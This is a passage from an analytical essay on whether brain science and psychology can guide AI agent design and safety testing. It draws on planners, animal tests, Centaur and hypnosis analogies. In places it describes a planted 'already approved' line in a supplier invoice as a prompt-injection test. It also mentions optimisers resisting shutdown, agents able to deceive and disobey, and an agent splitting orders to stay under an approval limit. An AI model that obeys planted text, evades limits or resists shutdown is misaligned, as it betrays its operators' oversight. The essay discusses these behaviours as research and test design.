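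They hope that such a system would acquire human inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that let people learn from a few examples. To find which biases AI lacks, they recommend looking for tasks on which people far outperform it, such as the ARC reasoning puzzles. AI has since largely closed the gap on ARC, which makes the puzzles a poor guide to what it is missing and makes Byrnes's bet against language models look riskier. This progress doesn't show that AI reasons as people do, and a module that engineers can inspect would still be useful.

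An experiment by Mineault and colleagues shows how hard it is to get a practical benefit from copying the brain's sensory systems. AI vision systems are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image that people hardly notice but that cause absurd errors. In a small simulation, a network already trained to resist attacks stood in for the brain. A second network learned either from its answers alone or from both its answers and its internal activity. With the smallest dataset, copying the internal activity raised accuracy under attack from 45% to 62%, but ordinary adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, reached 68%. Combining the two methods gained at most about one further percentage point. Most earlier studies of real brain data had compared their networks only with undefended ones, so they could not have shown whether copying the brain improves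 on adversarial training.

Recordings of the human brain also compete with simply asking people questions. Speech conveys about 39 bits per second, while the best result from functional MRI in the roadmap's survey was about 7. Recordings could still be useful where people can't report what is going on in their heads. But an attempt to fine-tune language models on scans of people making moral decisions has so far produced no benefit, possibly because there was too little data.

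The verdict on loss functions matters most for Byrnes and Marblestone, because a loss function is a training signal. Researchers often look for the brain's loss functions by training networks on different tasks and checking which network best predicts brain activity. But one study found that a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English predicted the brain activity of English-speaking podcast listeners equally well, though the listeners presumably weren't translating from German. A network can therefore match brain activity well without sharing the brain's loss function. For vision, the match scores had barely improved in six years. Mineault and colleagues also found surprisingly little research on how the brain encodes its intrinsic rewards, which are what Byrnes would want to copy.

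Progress since the roadmap has been modest. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, still describes neuroscience and AI as only loosely connected. It mainly anticipates gains in the scope and efficiency of AI, which wouldn't necessarily make AI safer. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety* cites a 2026 experiment in which electrical recordings from the human scalp improved a language model's performance by changing how much weight it gave to different pieces of text. This is a step towards connecting brains to models, but the benefit was to performance rather than safety.

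### Are people safe enough to copy?

Human intelligence has also produced wars, genocides and weapons of mass destruction. Baldi and Segerie argue that it is not safe by itself, and that people have survived it thanks to many layers of protection. The first is an inborn sense of empathy. Parents then teach children how to behave, communities give them explicit principles, other people keep an eye on them, and laws, police and prisons deal with many of those who do harm anyway. The purchasing employee, for example, is restrained by her manager, an auditor and criminal law as well as by her conscience.

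If Baldi and Segerie are right, a perfect copy of the brain's social drives would provide only one layer of protection. A commenter on *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, a similar proposal to find out why we trust some people, noted that nobody suggests putting children or chimpanzees in charge of training AI, although both have social instincts. A great deal must therefore happen between having the instincts and being trustworthy. Machines also lack much of the outer protection. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes AI systems as still unconstrained by the social norms and institutions that constrain people.

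Mineault and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They agree that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce its faults, and propose copying selectively, keeping robust perception and the capacity for cooperation while leaving out aggression and the pursuit of power. Byrnes similarly plans to edit the drives before installing them. This is a good reply if the desirable traits can be separated from the undesirable ones, but they may not be separable. Wanting other people's approval makes people considerate, but it also makes them flatter their bosses and hide their mistakes. To keep one of these effects and remove the others, researchers would need to know how the drive produces each of them, and they are a long way from knowing that for human social drives.

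Even a successful copy might be no more reliable than a decent person, and Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, thinks this is the most we should expect. He defines bounded alignment as behaviour that is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily optimal, to almost everyone it affects. He argues that a useful general agent, even a robot waiter, needs autonomy, imagination and the ability to set its own goals, and that these abilities would also let it deceive and disobey. Few accountants steal from their employers, though most know how, so showing that such an agent could do harm does not establish how often it would.

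"Almost always acceptable" may also be too low a standard for software. If an unusual invoice would fool one purchasing employee in a hundred, a chain that received it at all 1,000 of its stores could expect about ten bad orders. If every store instead used the same AI model, and the invoice reliably fooled that model, there would be 1,000 bad orders. Baldi and Segerie point out that AI systems, unlike brains, can be copied quickly and exactly, which is one reason they want safety research specific to AI alongside the lessons from people.

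### Brains and language models learn differently

Language models are usually trained on text first and taught how to behave afterwards, which Minai compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. He fears that the resulting good behaviour is superficial. Children learn about the world and about right and wrong at the same time, over about two decades. Hunger, curiosity and other drives reinforce what they learn, and a language model has nothing that clearly corresponds to these drives. Because most of the process is different, a finding about how children acquire a conscience may not hold for a model.

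People who hold the more demanding view can accept all this. Byrnes takes it as a reason to prepare for a different kind of AI, and Marblestone takes it as showing what is missing. Minai sympathises with the roadmap's aims but considers its methods too ambitious for current neuroscience and machine learning. He would rather borrow the general pattern of human development by training agents in stages and teaching them values suited to their abilities at each stage. He concedes that values learned this way might still fail under stress, as people's values do.

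Developers could try a version of this on language models without first mapping the hypothalamus. They could train two models on the same material, one with the ethical lessons spread throughout its training and the other with all of them at the end, and then measure how easily outsiders could use prompts to override those lessons in each model. If the lessons were harder to override in the first model, that would be good evidence, from language models rather than children, for teaching values early.

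## The view that psychology supplies ideas and tests, but not evidence

The idea for an experiment like that would come from child development, but the evidence would come from language models. Many researchers would use all of psychology this way. They borrow freely from it when designing an agent or an experiment, and they don't worry much if the comparison is loose, because their claims about the agent rest on measurements of the agent.

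*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) applies this approach to design. Psychologists have spent decades working out how people break a hard problem into smaller jobs, and an engineer can give each of those jobs to a separate language model. Researchers may want to mimic human behaviour, model the brain or solve an engineering problem, and Momennejad (2022) warns in *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI* that progress on one of these goals does not necessarily bring progress on the others. A planner that Momennejad helped to build illustrates both the approach and the warning.

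### A planner modelled on the prefrontal cortex

When researchers asked language models for a route through a building described in text, the models often proposed moving between rooms that weren't connected. But when asked separately, the same models could often say correctly that those rooms weren't connected. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) concluded that the models had many of the abilities that planning requires but couldn't coordinate them. They therefore built the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), which gives each part of planning to a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 with its own instructions and, usually, two or three examples.

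| Module | Job | Brain region its designers compare it to |
|---|---|---|
| Task decomposer | Sets an intermediate goal | Anterior prefrontal cortex |
| Actor | Proposes moves | None named |
| Monitor | Rejects moves that break the rules and explains why | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Predictor | Works out where each move would lead | Orbitofrontal cortex |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many steps would then remain | Orbitofrontal cortex |
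| Orchestrator | Decides whether the goal has been reached | Anterior prefrontal cortex |

At each step, the Actor proposes two moves, and the Monitor sends back any illegal ones for the Actor to try again. The Predictor and Evaluator then look two moves ahead, and the planner takes the move that leads to the most promising position. The planner repeats this until the Orchestrator determines that it has reached the goal or until it runs out of moves.

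One of the tests was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. GPT-4 had probably read about the puzzle, so Mondal and colleagues disguised it as a problem about moving numbers between lists. Other tests involved finding routes through a network of rooms, planning deliveries by truck and aeroplane, and solving a block-stacking puzzle with arbitrary names for the objects and actions. They compared MAP with GPT-4 alone and with other methods, including worked examples, written reasoning, a debate between copies of the model, and a simpler kind of search. The table gives the percentage of problems each method solved, averaged over runs where there were several.

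| Task | GPT-4 alone | Best other method | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step route | 20 | 50 | 95 |
| Route to the larger reward | 54 | 91 | 100 |
| The same, after a connection changes | 54 | 69 | 85 |
| The same, after the rewards change | 31 | 54 | 48 |
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 11 | 46 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Deliveries | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Disguised block-stacking | 0.2 | 10.6 | 27.4 |

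MAP beat the other methods on every task in the table except the one with changed rewards. There were only 13 problems for each reward task and 24 for the three-disk puzzle. MAP's instructions also included a known strategy for the Tower of Hanoi. When Mondal and colleagues gave that strategy to the simpler methods, the best of them solved 50% of the three-disk problems, well short of MAP's 74%. MAP also used a lot of computation, with about 43 calls to GPT-4 per three-disk problem.

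MAP scored 87.7% on a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop. People had scored 87.0% on a similar sample. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) would call this human-level performance. A system can achieve that by methods quite unlike human thought, so the similar scores don't show whether MAP reasons as people do.

### What an ablation can credit

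Mondal and colleagues then removed parts of the planner and gave it the three-disk puzzle again. Its score fell from 74% to 50% without the task decomposer, to 32% without the search and to 27% without the Monitor. Without the Monitor, 31% of its moves also broke the rules, compared with none before.

These are good reasons to believe that checking moves helped GPT-4 with this puzzle, but not that the check helped because it resembles the anterior cingulate. Testing that would require comparing two monitors that differ in how closely they follow the brain. MAP's Monitor doesn't follow it very closely. In the theory of Botvinick and colleagues, the cingulate detects that incompatible responses are active at the same time, which it can do without knowing which response is right. The Monitor compares each move with the rules and vetoes the illegal ones. MAP would still solve 74% of the puzzles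 if neuroscientists decided that the cingulate does something else.

Mondal and colleagues explain that they needed a Monitor because language models tend to break the constraints of a task. An engineer could have noticed that without knowing any neuroscience. An earlier version of the paper, *A Prefrontal Cortex-inspired Architecture for Planning in Large Language Models*, concluded that the results showed the benefit of using knowledge from cognitive neuroscience. The later version credits "a modular and multi-agent approach", which is much closer to what the ablations support, since removing a module can't show where the idea for it came from.

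For another system, researchers have tested the brain-inspired part against an ordinary replacement. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore laboratory Sapient, is a small network that solves ARC reasoning puzzles. Its slow planning module and fast working module are inspired by the different speeds at which the brain processes information. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* replaced both modules with a transformer of the same size, the standard kind of network behind language models. The transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM, without tuning and with less computation. An outer loop that feeds the network's answer back in for revision affected the score far more. Allowing one revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

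ARC Prize later gave its top paper award for 2025 to a paper on a single network about a quarter of HRM's size. The network scored about 45% on the first version of the puzzles, compared with the 41% that HRM's designers had reported. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) accepts that the two modules were not the core reason for HRM's performance. Resemblance to the brain does not help predict which parts will work if any part that works can be called brain-like afterwards. The outer loop, for example, could be called brain-like because the brain has many feedback connections.

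The same standard applies to claims about safety. In a Microsoft talk, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, Momennejad said that MAP could improve accuracy, reliability and "potentially safety". MAP made no illegal moves in the Tower of Hanoi, which is promising, but the puzzle's rules are short and exact, and a few lines of code could check whether a move is legal. A purchasing agent has to deal with vague rules and suppliers who may try to mislead it, so by Momennejad's own rubric, MAP's success at the puzzle doesn't establish that it would succeed at purchasing.

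MAP's results are also several model generations old. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) reports that GPT-4 could complete half of the tasks that take a person 4 minutes, while Anthropic's Mythos can complete half of those that take 16 hours. Newer models may do much of the Monitor's work in their own reasoning traces. Only rerunning the comparison with these models would show whether separate modules still help.

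### PsychoAgent's narrower claim

*PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) also borrows from the anterior cingulate, but says it does so "only at the functional level" and does not simulate the brain. Its agent plays a character with a personality, a mood and a past. The controller is a language model that reads about the current situation, along with ten factual and ten emotional memories, and decides what the character says and does. To choose the emotional memories, software finds the 30 closest in meaning to the situation, then keeps the ten with the highest salience, a score for emotional importance.

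Amanlou and colleagues tested this in three scenarios. In one, Sara finds a late electricity notice and Bob says the missed payment is no big deal. Each scenario had 36 emotional memories, ten of which the researchers had marked in advance as critical to the conflict. The full system retrieved an average of 9.3 of these ten. The average fell to 5.0 when the software ignored salience, and to 6.7 when it also kept facts and emotions in a single store. Five raters then scored 27 responses without knowing which version had produced them. The three versions averaged 4.76, 4.62 and 4.60 out of 5, differences that were not statistically significant.

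The retrieval result is less impressive than it looks, because the hand-written scenarios came with the salience scores already filled in. In Sara's case, every critical memory had a salience of at least 0.82 and no other memory scored above 0.78, so sorting by salience was almost bound to find the critical ones. All three versions also used the same controller, so the experiment couldn't show whether the part inspired by the cingulate helped. Amanlou and colleagues conclude only that sorting by salience changes which memories reach the model, and say they haven't established any improvement in behaviour.

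### When a test moves between species

Psychology can also supply tests, but a test that works on people may measure something else in another kind of subject. This is a recurring problem in animal research. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (Loyant, Collins and Joly, 2025) reviewed 143 papers and found that researchers often gave little reason to think their tasks measured inhibitory control.

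The most common test is the cylinder task. An animal first learns to take food from the ends of an opaque tube. The experimenter then substitutes a transparent tube, and the animal must still go to the end instead of reaching straight for the visible food. Another test is the A-not-B task, the hiding game in which Diamond's infants reached back to the previous hiding place.

Great apes do very well at the A-not-B task, while five Asian elephants scored zero. Crows and parrots generally fail it too, but New Caledonian crows did about as well as primates after researchers trained them to follow food that a person was moving. The crows may have struggled to track a human hand, a skill that matters more to animals that forage with hands than to those that use a beak. Pheasants do better at the cylinder task if they have had experience with transparent surfaces, so a low score could mean that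 an animal can't restrain itself or just that it isn't used to such surfaces.

Tests that supposedly measure the same ability can also disagree within one species. Great apes are close to perfect on the cylinder task but succeed only 24% of the time on a swinging-door task, where pushing the door in front of the food knocks the food out of reach. Several studies of dogs found no significant correlation between the common tests. This is partly because some tests don't give repeatable results. Rhesus macaques gave consistent results two weeks apart on three tests, but New Zealand robins did not repeat their cylinder scores over a year. A test with unrepeatable results can't correlate well with anything. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.4 (where 1 means no random error), even a perfect correlation between the underlying abilities would appear as a correlation of about 0.4.

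### What a human test needs before its score means anything

Suppose a researcher adapts the A-not-B task for the supermarket's purchasing agent. The agent handles twenty orders while the approval limit is $10,000, and then the company lowers the limit to $5,000. The next order is for $7,000, and the agent submits it without asking for approval. The researcher can't yet tell whether the agent failed to suppress the old rule.

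She first has to show that the old limit still affects the agent's behavior. If the agent has acquired something like a habit, it should make more mistakes after forty orders under the old limit than after five. She also needs to rule out simpler explanations, for example by checking that the agent can state the new limit when asked. This check serves the same purpose as testing whether a crow can follow a hand.

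The pattern of mistakes also matters. Loyant and colleagues recommend adding a third cup that has never held food to the A-not-B task, to distinguish reaching for the old cup from choosing at random. Here, an agent stuck on the old limit should submit the $7,000 order but still treat orders of $3,000 and $12,000 correctly. If it gets those wrong too, it is probably confused rather than stuck on the old limit.

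The result then has to hold up when she changes the wording or runs the test again. Retesting is easier in one respect than with macaques, because a model that keeps no memory between sessions can't learn from the first test. But the developer may replace the model next month, and she would have to start again with what is in effect a new subject. She should also check that agents with good scores do well on other tests of the same ability and break fewer rules at work. Without such checks, language models' existing scores on the Stroop task and similar tasks are hard to interpret.

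*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) recommends varying an agent's role, goals, memory, partners and rules to find out which part of the system a behaviour comes from. The researcher could delete the twenty earlier orders from the context window. If the mistakes disappeared, the company could fix the problem by clearing old orders whenever a rule changed, whether or not "inhibitory control" was the right name for the fault.

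### Systems that nobody can test yet

This view assumes there is an agent to test. Governments and companies also have to make decisions about systems that don't exist yet. And some of the most important questions may be too dangerous to answer by experiment, such as whether a very powerful system would behave well once nobody could stop it. In these cases, refusing to count what we know about people as evidence could look like throwing away the best evidence available.

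Defenders of the moderate position can agree that human psychology should influence what researchers worry about and test first, but reply that people may not be the best evidence, because existing AI systems are often more like future ones than people are. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro to write an app for practising chess endgames. The models could write the code for a working chessboard, but they often filled it with illegal positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the board but would have checked that the app served its purpose. Intuitions about people are therefore an unreliable guide to what such a system will do next.

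The same paper contains a more precise example. Let t₅₀ be the length of task that a system completes half the time, and t₈₀ the length it completes 80% of the time, both measured by how long the task takes a person. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute, t₈₀/t₅₀ is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32. For frontier models from GPT-4 to Mythos the ratio is about 0.2, and for people it is about 0.04. A lower ratio means that success falls away more slowly as tasks get longer. To see how much this matters, suppose that the chance of success at length t follows a Weibull curve, a common choice for this kind of data:

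S(t) = exp(−ln 2 · (t/t₅₀)ᵏ).

The ratios imply that k is about 0.70 for the models and 0.35 for people. On tasks ten times as long as t₅₀, people would succeed about 21% of the time and the models about 3%. Predicting an agent's success rate on such tasks from the human pattern would give a figure about seven times too high. Earlier models would have been a much better guide, since their ratio stayed near 0.2 while t₅₀ grew 240-fold.

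This reply is weaker if future systems differ greatly from today's. If Byrnes is right that researchers will build AI with something like the brain's steering subsystem, evidence from language models will become less relevant and evidence from people more so. Even then, engineers would presumably build small versions first, and could test whether the borrowed drives had the expected effects. Those tests would leave some questions about the full-sized system open, and a comparison with people might be the only basis for answering them. Such answers would warrant little confidence, which would give a company a reason not to build a powerful system yet.

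## The view that these analogies mislead

Researchers who mean to borrow only ideas and tests from psychology usually borrow its vocabulary too. An engineer may call part of an agent a "monitor" because the word came with the idea, and still intend to measure what the part does. Sceptics doubt that people can borrow the words without the assumptions behind them. They also object that other analogies fit about as well and lead to opposite advice, that similar behaviour is poor evidence of a similar mechanism, and that talk about brains persuades people more than it should.

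### Names that assume the answer

The complaint about names dates back to McDermott (1976), who in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* made fun of AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, he writes that someone who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He recommended calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 does any understanding. He admitted making the same kind of mistake himself.

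Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, retells a related point from McDermott on Read the Sequences. A program might store the "fact" that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program seems to contain much less knowledge. If every name is replaced with a random symbol, nobody can tell whether the program is about happiness or hamburgers.

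We can do the same to the supermarket's purchasing agent. Bandara and colleagues pair its compliance check with inhibitory control, but we can call the check G0034 instead. G0034 is an instruction in a prompt, and after reading it the model usually writes ESCALATE when it should. This description leaves open how often the model fails to write the word, whether it ever writes the word and places the order anyway, and whether a persuasive message from a supplier changes the result. The term "inhibitory control" makes these questions seem partly answered, because in a person it means an ability to hold back a response that is already under way. The models that Chen and colleagues tested could judge that an action should be blocked and still prefer to take it.

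Defenders can reply that computing is full of borrowed names and that most do no harm. People don't expect a computer's memory to get worse with age, for example. A familiar name also helps a manager understand roughly what a component is for, and a name with decades of psychology research behind it can suggest tests that "G0034" would not. McDermott's phrase "until proven innocent" also allows a researcher to keep a name after showing that it fits.

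This is a fair defence of borrowed names in general, but computer memory is a favourable example. Engineers know exactly what it does, so the word can't mislead them. A name is most likely to mislead people when they know nothing else about the thing it names, and engineers know far less about what happens inside a language model when it reads "do not submit this order".

### The hypnotised employee

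Bandara and colleagues compare the agent to an employee who thinks before she acts. In *Automatic minds*, Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025) also start from the science of executive control but conclude that language models are like people under hypnosis.

Riva and colleagues rely on a theory by the psychologists Norman and Shallice, who divided the control of action into two parts. One part automatically settles the competition between routine responses. The other, the supervisory attentional system, intervenes when a situation is new or difficult. Riva and colleagues argue that hypnosis weakens the supervisory system and leaves the automatic part working, so a hypnotised person can do complicated things fluently while accepting contradictions, missing errors and letting the hypnotist's words override what she knows. They argue that a language model has only the automatic part, and that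 the user's prompt serves as a temporary external supervisor. They insist that this is "not merely an analogy", although they acknowledge that a model has no body or inner experience and learns quite differently from a person.

The two comparisons lead to different expectations about the same agent.

| Question | If the agent is like a deliberating employee | If the agent is like a hypnotised person |
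|---|---|---|
| What does the reasoning trace show? | Why the agent acted | A plausible story that may leave out the real cause |
| What if a supplier's document contains planted instructions? | The agent compares them with its rules | The agent tends to follow them |
| Does checking its own plan help? | Yes, because the agent uses its judgement there | Sometimes, but the same suggestible system does the checking |
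| What should the company invest in? | Clear rules, with reasons | Outside supervision and separate monitors |

Some evidence supports each analogy. The supermarket agent resisted a misleading input in nine runs out of ten, as a sensible employee would. But prompt injection does work on language models, and Riva and colleagues compare it in detail to hypnotic suggestion. The agent's two errors fit either analogy. Bandara and colleagues liken them to an employee talking herself out of a rule, but Riva and colleagues could just as easily liken them to a hypnotised person making up a reason for what she was going to do anyway.

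The hypnosis comparison is also hard to prove wrong. Riva and colleagues report that hypnosis reduces activity in the anterior cingulate, which they interpret as weakened conflict monitoring. They interpret the increased activity seen there in some highly hypnotisable people as a sign that the brain detects the conflict but can't act on it. They also argue that a model might predict its own failures accurately and still lack real self-knowledge, because a hypnotised person can also predict that she won't be able to lift an arm she has been told is heavy.

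Yudkowsky criticised this way of reasoning in several blog posts in 2008, including *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* and *Failure By Analogy*. Some people had great hopes for artificial neural networks because they resembled the human brain. Yudkowsky asked why they had chosen the human brain and not an earthworm's, which is also made of neurons. A surface resemblance doesn't tell us which of the many similar things a new system will behave like. For that we need to know what causes the behaviour. The same is true of the purchasing agent. Conscientious, hypnotised and crooked employees all have a prefrontal cortex, so resembling one is no reason to expect the agent to behave like the conscientious employees.

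Two analogies can disagree without either being wrong, though. The same employee can think carefully about one purchase and fall for a con artist on the next, and an agent might likewise weigh its rules well in some conditions and be highly suggestible in others. The disagreement also suggests an experiment. A researcher could rerun the $45,000 order many times and, in half of the runs, add a line to the supplier's invoice saying that head office has already approved it. If the added line made the agent submit the order far more often, and its traces showed some other reason, the hypnosis comparison would fit better. The company would then know how its agent responds to planted text and wouldn't need either comparison to predict it.

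### From matching behaviour to matching mechanism

Suppose the agent passed this test and behaved just as a good employee would. It would be natural to conclude that it works like one, and Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, explain what is wrong with that conclusion. They were writing about neuroscientists who use neural networks to learn about the brain, which is the opposite direction from using the brain to learn about agents. Both directions depend on the same step from similar behaviour to similar workings. For the purchasing agent, the argument would go like this:

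1. If the agent controls itself as a person does, it will stop at the $45,000 order.
2. The agent stopped at the $45,000 order.
3. Therefore, the agent controls itself as a person does.

The argument is that if the agent controls itself as a person does, it will stop, and it does stop, so it must control itself as a person does. This inference, known as affirming the consequent, is invalid because the agent could stop for some other reason. A short conventional program would also have stopped the order, and nobody would credit it with self-control.

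We could make the argument valid by reversing its first line to P → Q: "If the agent stops at the order, it controls itself as a person does." The conclusion would follow, but the conventional program shows that the new premise is false. Guest and Martin argue that neuroscientists don't really believe such premises either. Anyone who accepts P → Q also has to accept that a system which doesn't work like a person won't match people's behaviour. Yet when a network fails to match human vision, as when an adversarial attack makes it mistake a panda for a gibbon, researchers usually still count its earlier matches as evidence that it works like a person, and treat the failure only as a reason to modify the network.

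Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two clocks that look identical from outside, one with clockwork inside and the other with a microchip. Both show the time, but you can't learn how the gears of one are arranged by opening the other. Very different mechanisms can do the same job, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

The best reply is that scientists rarely prove anything by deduction. A match between an agent and a person might still make a shared mechanism more probable, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

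odds after the match = odds before × P(match | same mechanism) / P(match | different mechanism).

Suppose we start with a 10% chance that the agent controls itself as people do. If it does, it has a 95% chance of stopping when ordered to, and if it works in some other way, it has a 90% chance. Seeing it stop raises our estimate to only about 10.5%. But if an agent that worked differently had only a 5% chance of stopping, seeing it stop would raise our estimate to about 68%.

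So behaviour can be good evidence about a mechanism if other mechanisms would probably fail the test. Guest and Martin caution that moving to probabilities doesn't remove the problem. To use the formula, someone has to estimate how often a different mechanism would produce the same behaviour, and researchers who compare agents with people seldom try. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a more demanding test of a network that seemed to classify objects as well as people did. Researchers rearranged an object's parts without changing the parts themselves, for example by moving one from above another to below it. People classified the rearranged object differently from the original, but the network did not.

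### The Centaur dispute

Centaur is a language model that imitates people in psychology experiments, and the debate over it shows how much we can conclude from a very close match to human behavior. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it by further training Llama, Meta's language model, on the choices of about 60,000 people in 160 experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). These included a go/no-go task and the digit-span task, in which people try to repeat a string of digits from memory. Centaur learned to predict which key each participant would press next.

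Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average score corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the choice a person made, against 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also did well when the researchers replaced the spaceships in a familiar game with magic carpets, added a third slot machine to a gambling game, and gave it a kind of logic problem missing from its training.

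Bowers and colleagues (2025) objected in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nobody had tested Centaur severely, that it lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, and that predicting behaviour is not explaining it. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story in Science (2025), gives examples of these missing limits. People can usually remember about seven digits, but Centaur could recall up to 256. In a reaction-time test, Bowers and colleagues could prompt it to respond in one millisecond. Bowers also made the same comparison with clocks as Guest and Martin.

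Centaur's training included data from people doing a digit-span task. It learned to predict their answers without acquiring whatever limits human memory. A company that inferred human-like self-control from an agent's ordinary behaviour could make a similar mistake, because the agent might behave like a person while relying on a different mechanism. The company would mainly want the inference for situations it hadn't tested, where the difference is most likely to affect behaviour.

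Binz concedes part of the criticism. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet offer a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but that he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new theories. The original paper gives an example of this use. People had to choose between two products on the basis of expert ratings, and another language model proposed a strategy they might be using. Binz and colleagues looked at choices that Centaur predicted correctly but the proposed strategy didn't, and used them to revise the strategy. The revised version predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did and, unlike Centaur, explained them in terms a human reader can understand.

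Later work gives Centaur's creators some defence against the charge of weak testing. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tried Centaur on tasks from outside its training set, and its extra training still improved its predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The gain is modest, but a model that had only memorised its training data wouldn't have made it.

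Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the suspicion that such models exploit patterns in the sequence of key presses and ignore the task. They trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data. When they hid the content of what participants had seen and the feedback participants had received, the models lost about three quarters of what they had learned. The models therefore use information about the task. Oh and Gobet still conclude that the models "commit to no mechanism" and explain nothing about how a person arrives at a choice.

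Their other results support that conclusion. A model with 0.6 billion weights predicted new participants' behavior in familiar experiments about as well as a reproduction of Centaur with 70 billion. If networks that differ more than a hundredfold in size match people about equally well, we can't tell from the match which of them, if any, works like a person. Harder tests were more informative, with the gap between the best and worst of eight comparable models almost nine times as wide on unfamiliar experiments as on familiar ones. The reply based on Bayes' rule would lead us to hope for this, but the unfamiliar experiments mostly separated large models from small ones, which isn't the same as separating human-like mechanisms from other kinds.

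The models inside most agents are also less like people to begin with than Centaur is. Developers train them to follow instructions and reason correctly, and Binz and colleagues found that this makes a model worse at predicting human choices. In the Qwen family of models, the average loss from instruction training grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small, and a company may prefer a purchasing agent that doesn't gamble like a person. But an argument from matching behaviour depends on the behaviour matching, and in this family at least, the training that makes models useful weakens the match more in newer models.

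### The appeal of brain talk

People may accept weak arguments of this kind because neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying, even when it adds nothing to them. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested this in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). In their study, 81 people with no training in neuroscience read descriptions of psychological findings, along with explanations that were either good or circular. Some of the explanations included irrelevant information about the brain. Participants rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to 3. The irrelevant information raised the average rating of circular explanations from −0.73 to 0.16 and made almost no difference to the rating of good ones.

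In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 college students in total. Students rated both good and bad explanations higher when they included irrelevant neuroscience, which raised ratings more than irrelevant material from social science or from prestigious sciences such as physics. Adding pictures of brain scans had no further effect on the ratings. Students who were better at analytical thinking were just as susceptible to the irrelevant neuroscience.

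Not every later study found the effect. Bennett and McLaughlin (2024), in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, combined 60 experiments from 28 publications and found a mild average effect that varied widely between studies. The effect was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they judged how convincing something was or gave a verdict as mock jurors. Deciding whether an agent is safe enough to use is more like giving a verdict, so the effect on that decision may be fairly small.

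It is also unclear whether these results apply to the people who build and approve agents. Weisberg and colleagues tested 48 experts in cognitive neuroscience or related fields and found that irrelevant neuroscience did not improve their ratings of explanations and made the good explanations less satisfying to them. But an engineer reading about an agent's "inhibitory control" is usually an expert in software and a novice in neuroscience, and neither Weisberg's group nor Fernandez-Duque's tested people like that. The explanations in their experiments also concerned human minds, and an engineer who knows that an agent has no brain might find the vocabulary less impressive. Researchers could find out by giving engineers two descriptions of the same agent, identical except for the brain labels, and asking how much testing they would want before using it.

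Even if the engineers turned out to be susceptible, the analogy could still be correct, because people can find a correct argument appealing for bad reasons. The experiments give readers a reason to check whether an argument about an agent still works without the neuroscience, and readers then have to judge the argument by the result.

### The sceptics' own pictures

Defenders also reply more generally that sceptics use analogies too. Much of the older work on AI risk pictures a pure optimiser, a system that always chooses whatever action best achieves a fixed goal. Such a system would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could no longer pursue its goal. A language model is not obviously like that. Although its training optimises something, the finished model doesn't necessarily pursue a goal of its own. Turner and Pope had a similar worry when they objected to studying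 AIXI-tl instead of people. Other critics use an analogy when they call language models "stochastic parrots".

An optimiser has one advantage over an employee or a parrot as a model, which is that theorists can define it exactly and prove results that hold for any system meeting the definition. But those proofs can't show that a particular agent meets the definition, even approximately. A sceptic who refuses to predict an agent's behaviour from research on employees, but predicts it from theorems about optimisers, needs the same kind of evidence that the agent fits the model.

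This reply adds no support for the comparison with employees, but it suggests that people who give up one picture of AI will probably fall back on another, perhaps without noticing, and that they might do better to use several. Someone who pictures a conscientious employee will check whether the purchasing agent understands what the $10,000 limit is for. Someone who pictures a hypnotised person will plant a false approval in an invoice. Someone who pictures an optimiser will give the agent a target for keeping the shelves full and see whether it starts placing five orders of $9,000. All three tests are easy to run, and the agent could pass any two and fail the other.

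## What must be shown before a finding about people counts as evidence about machines

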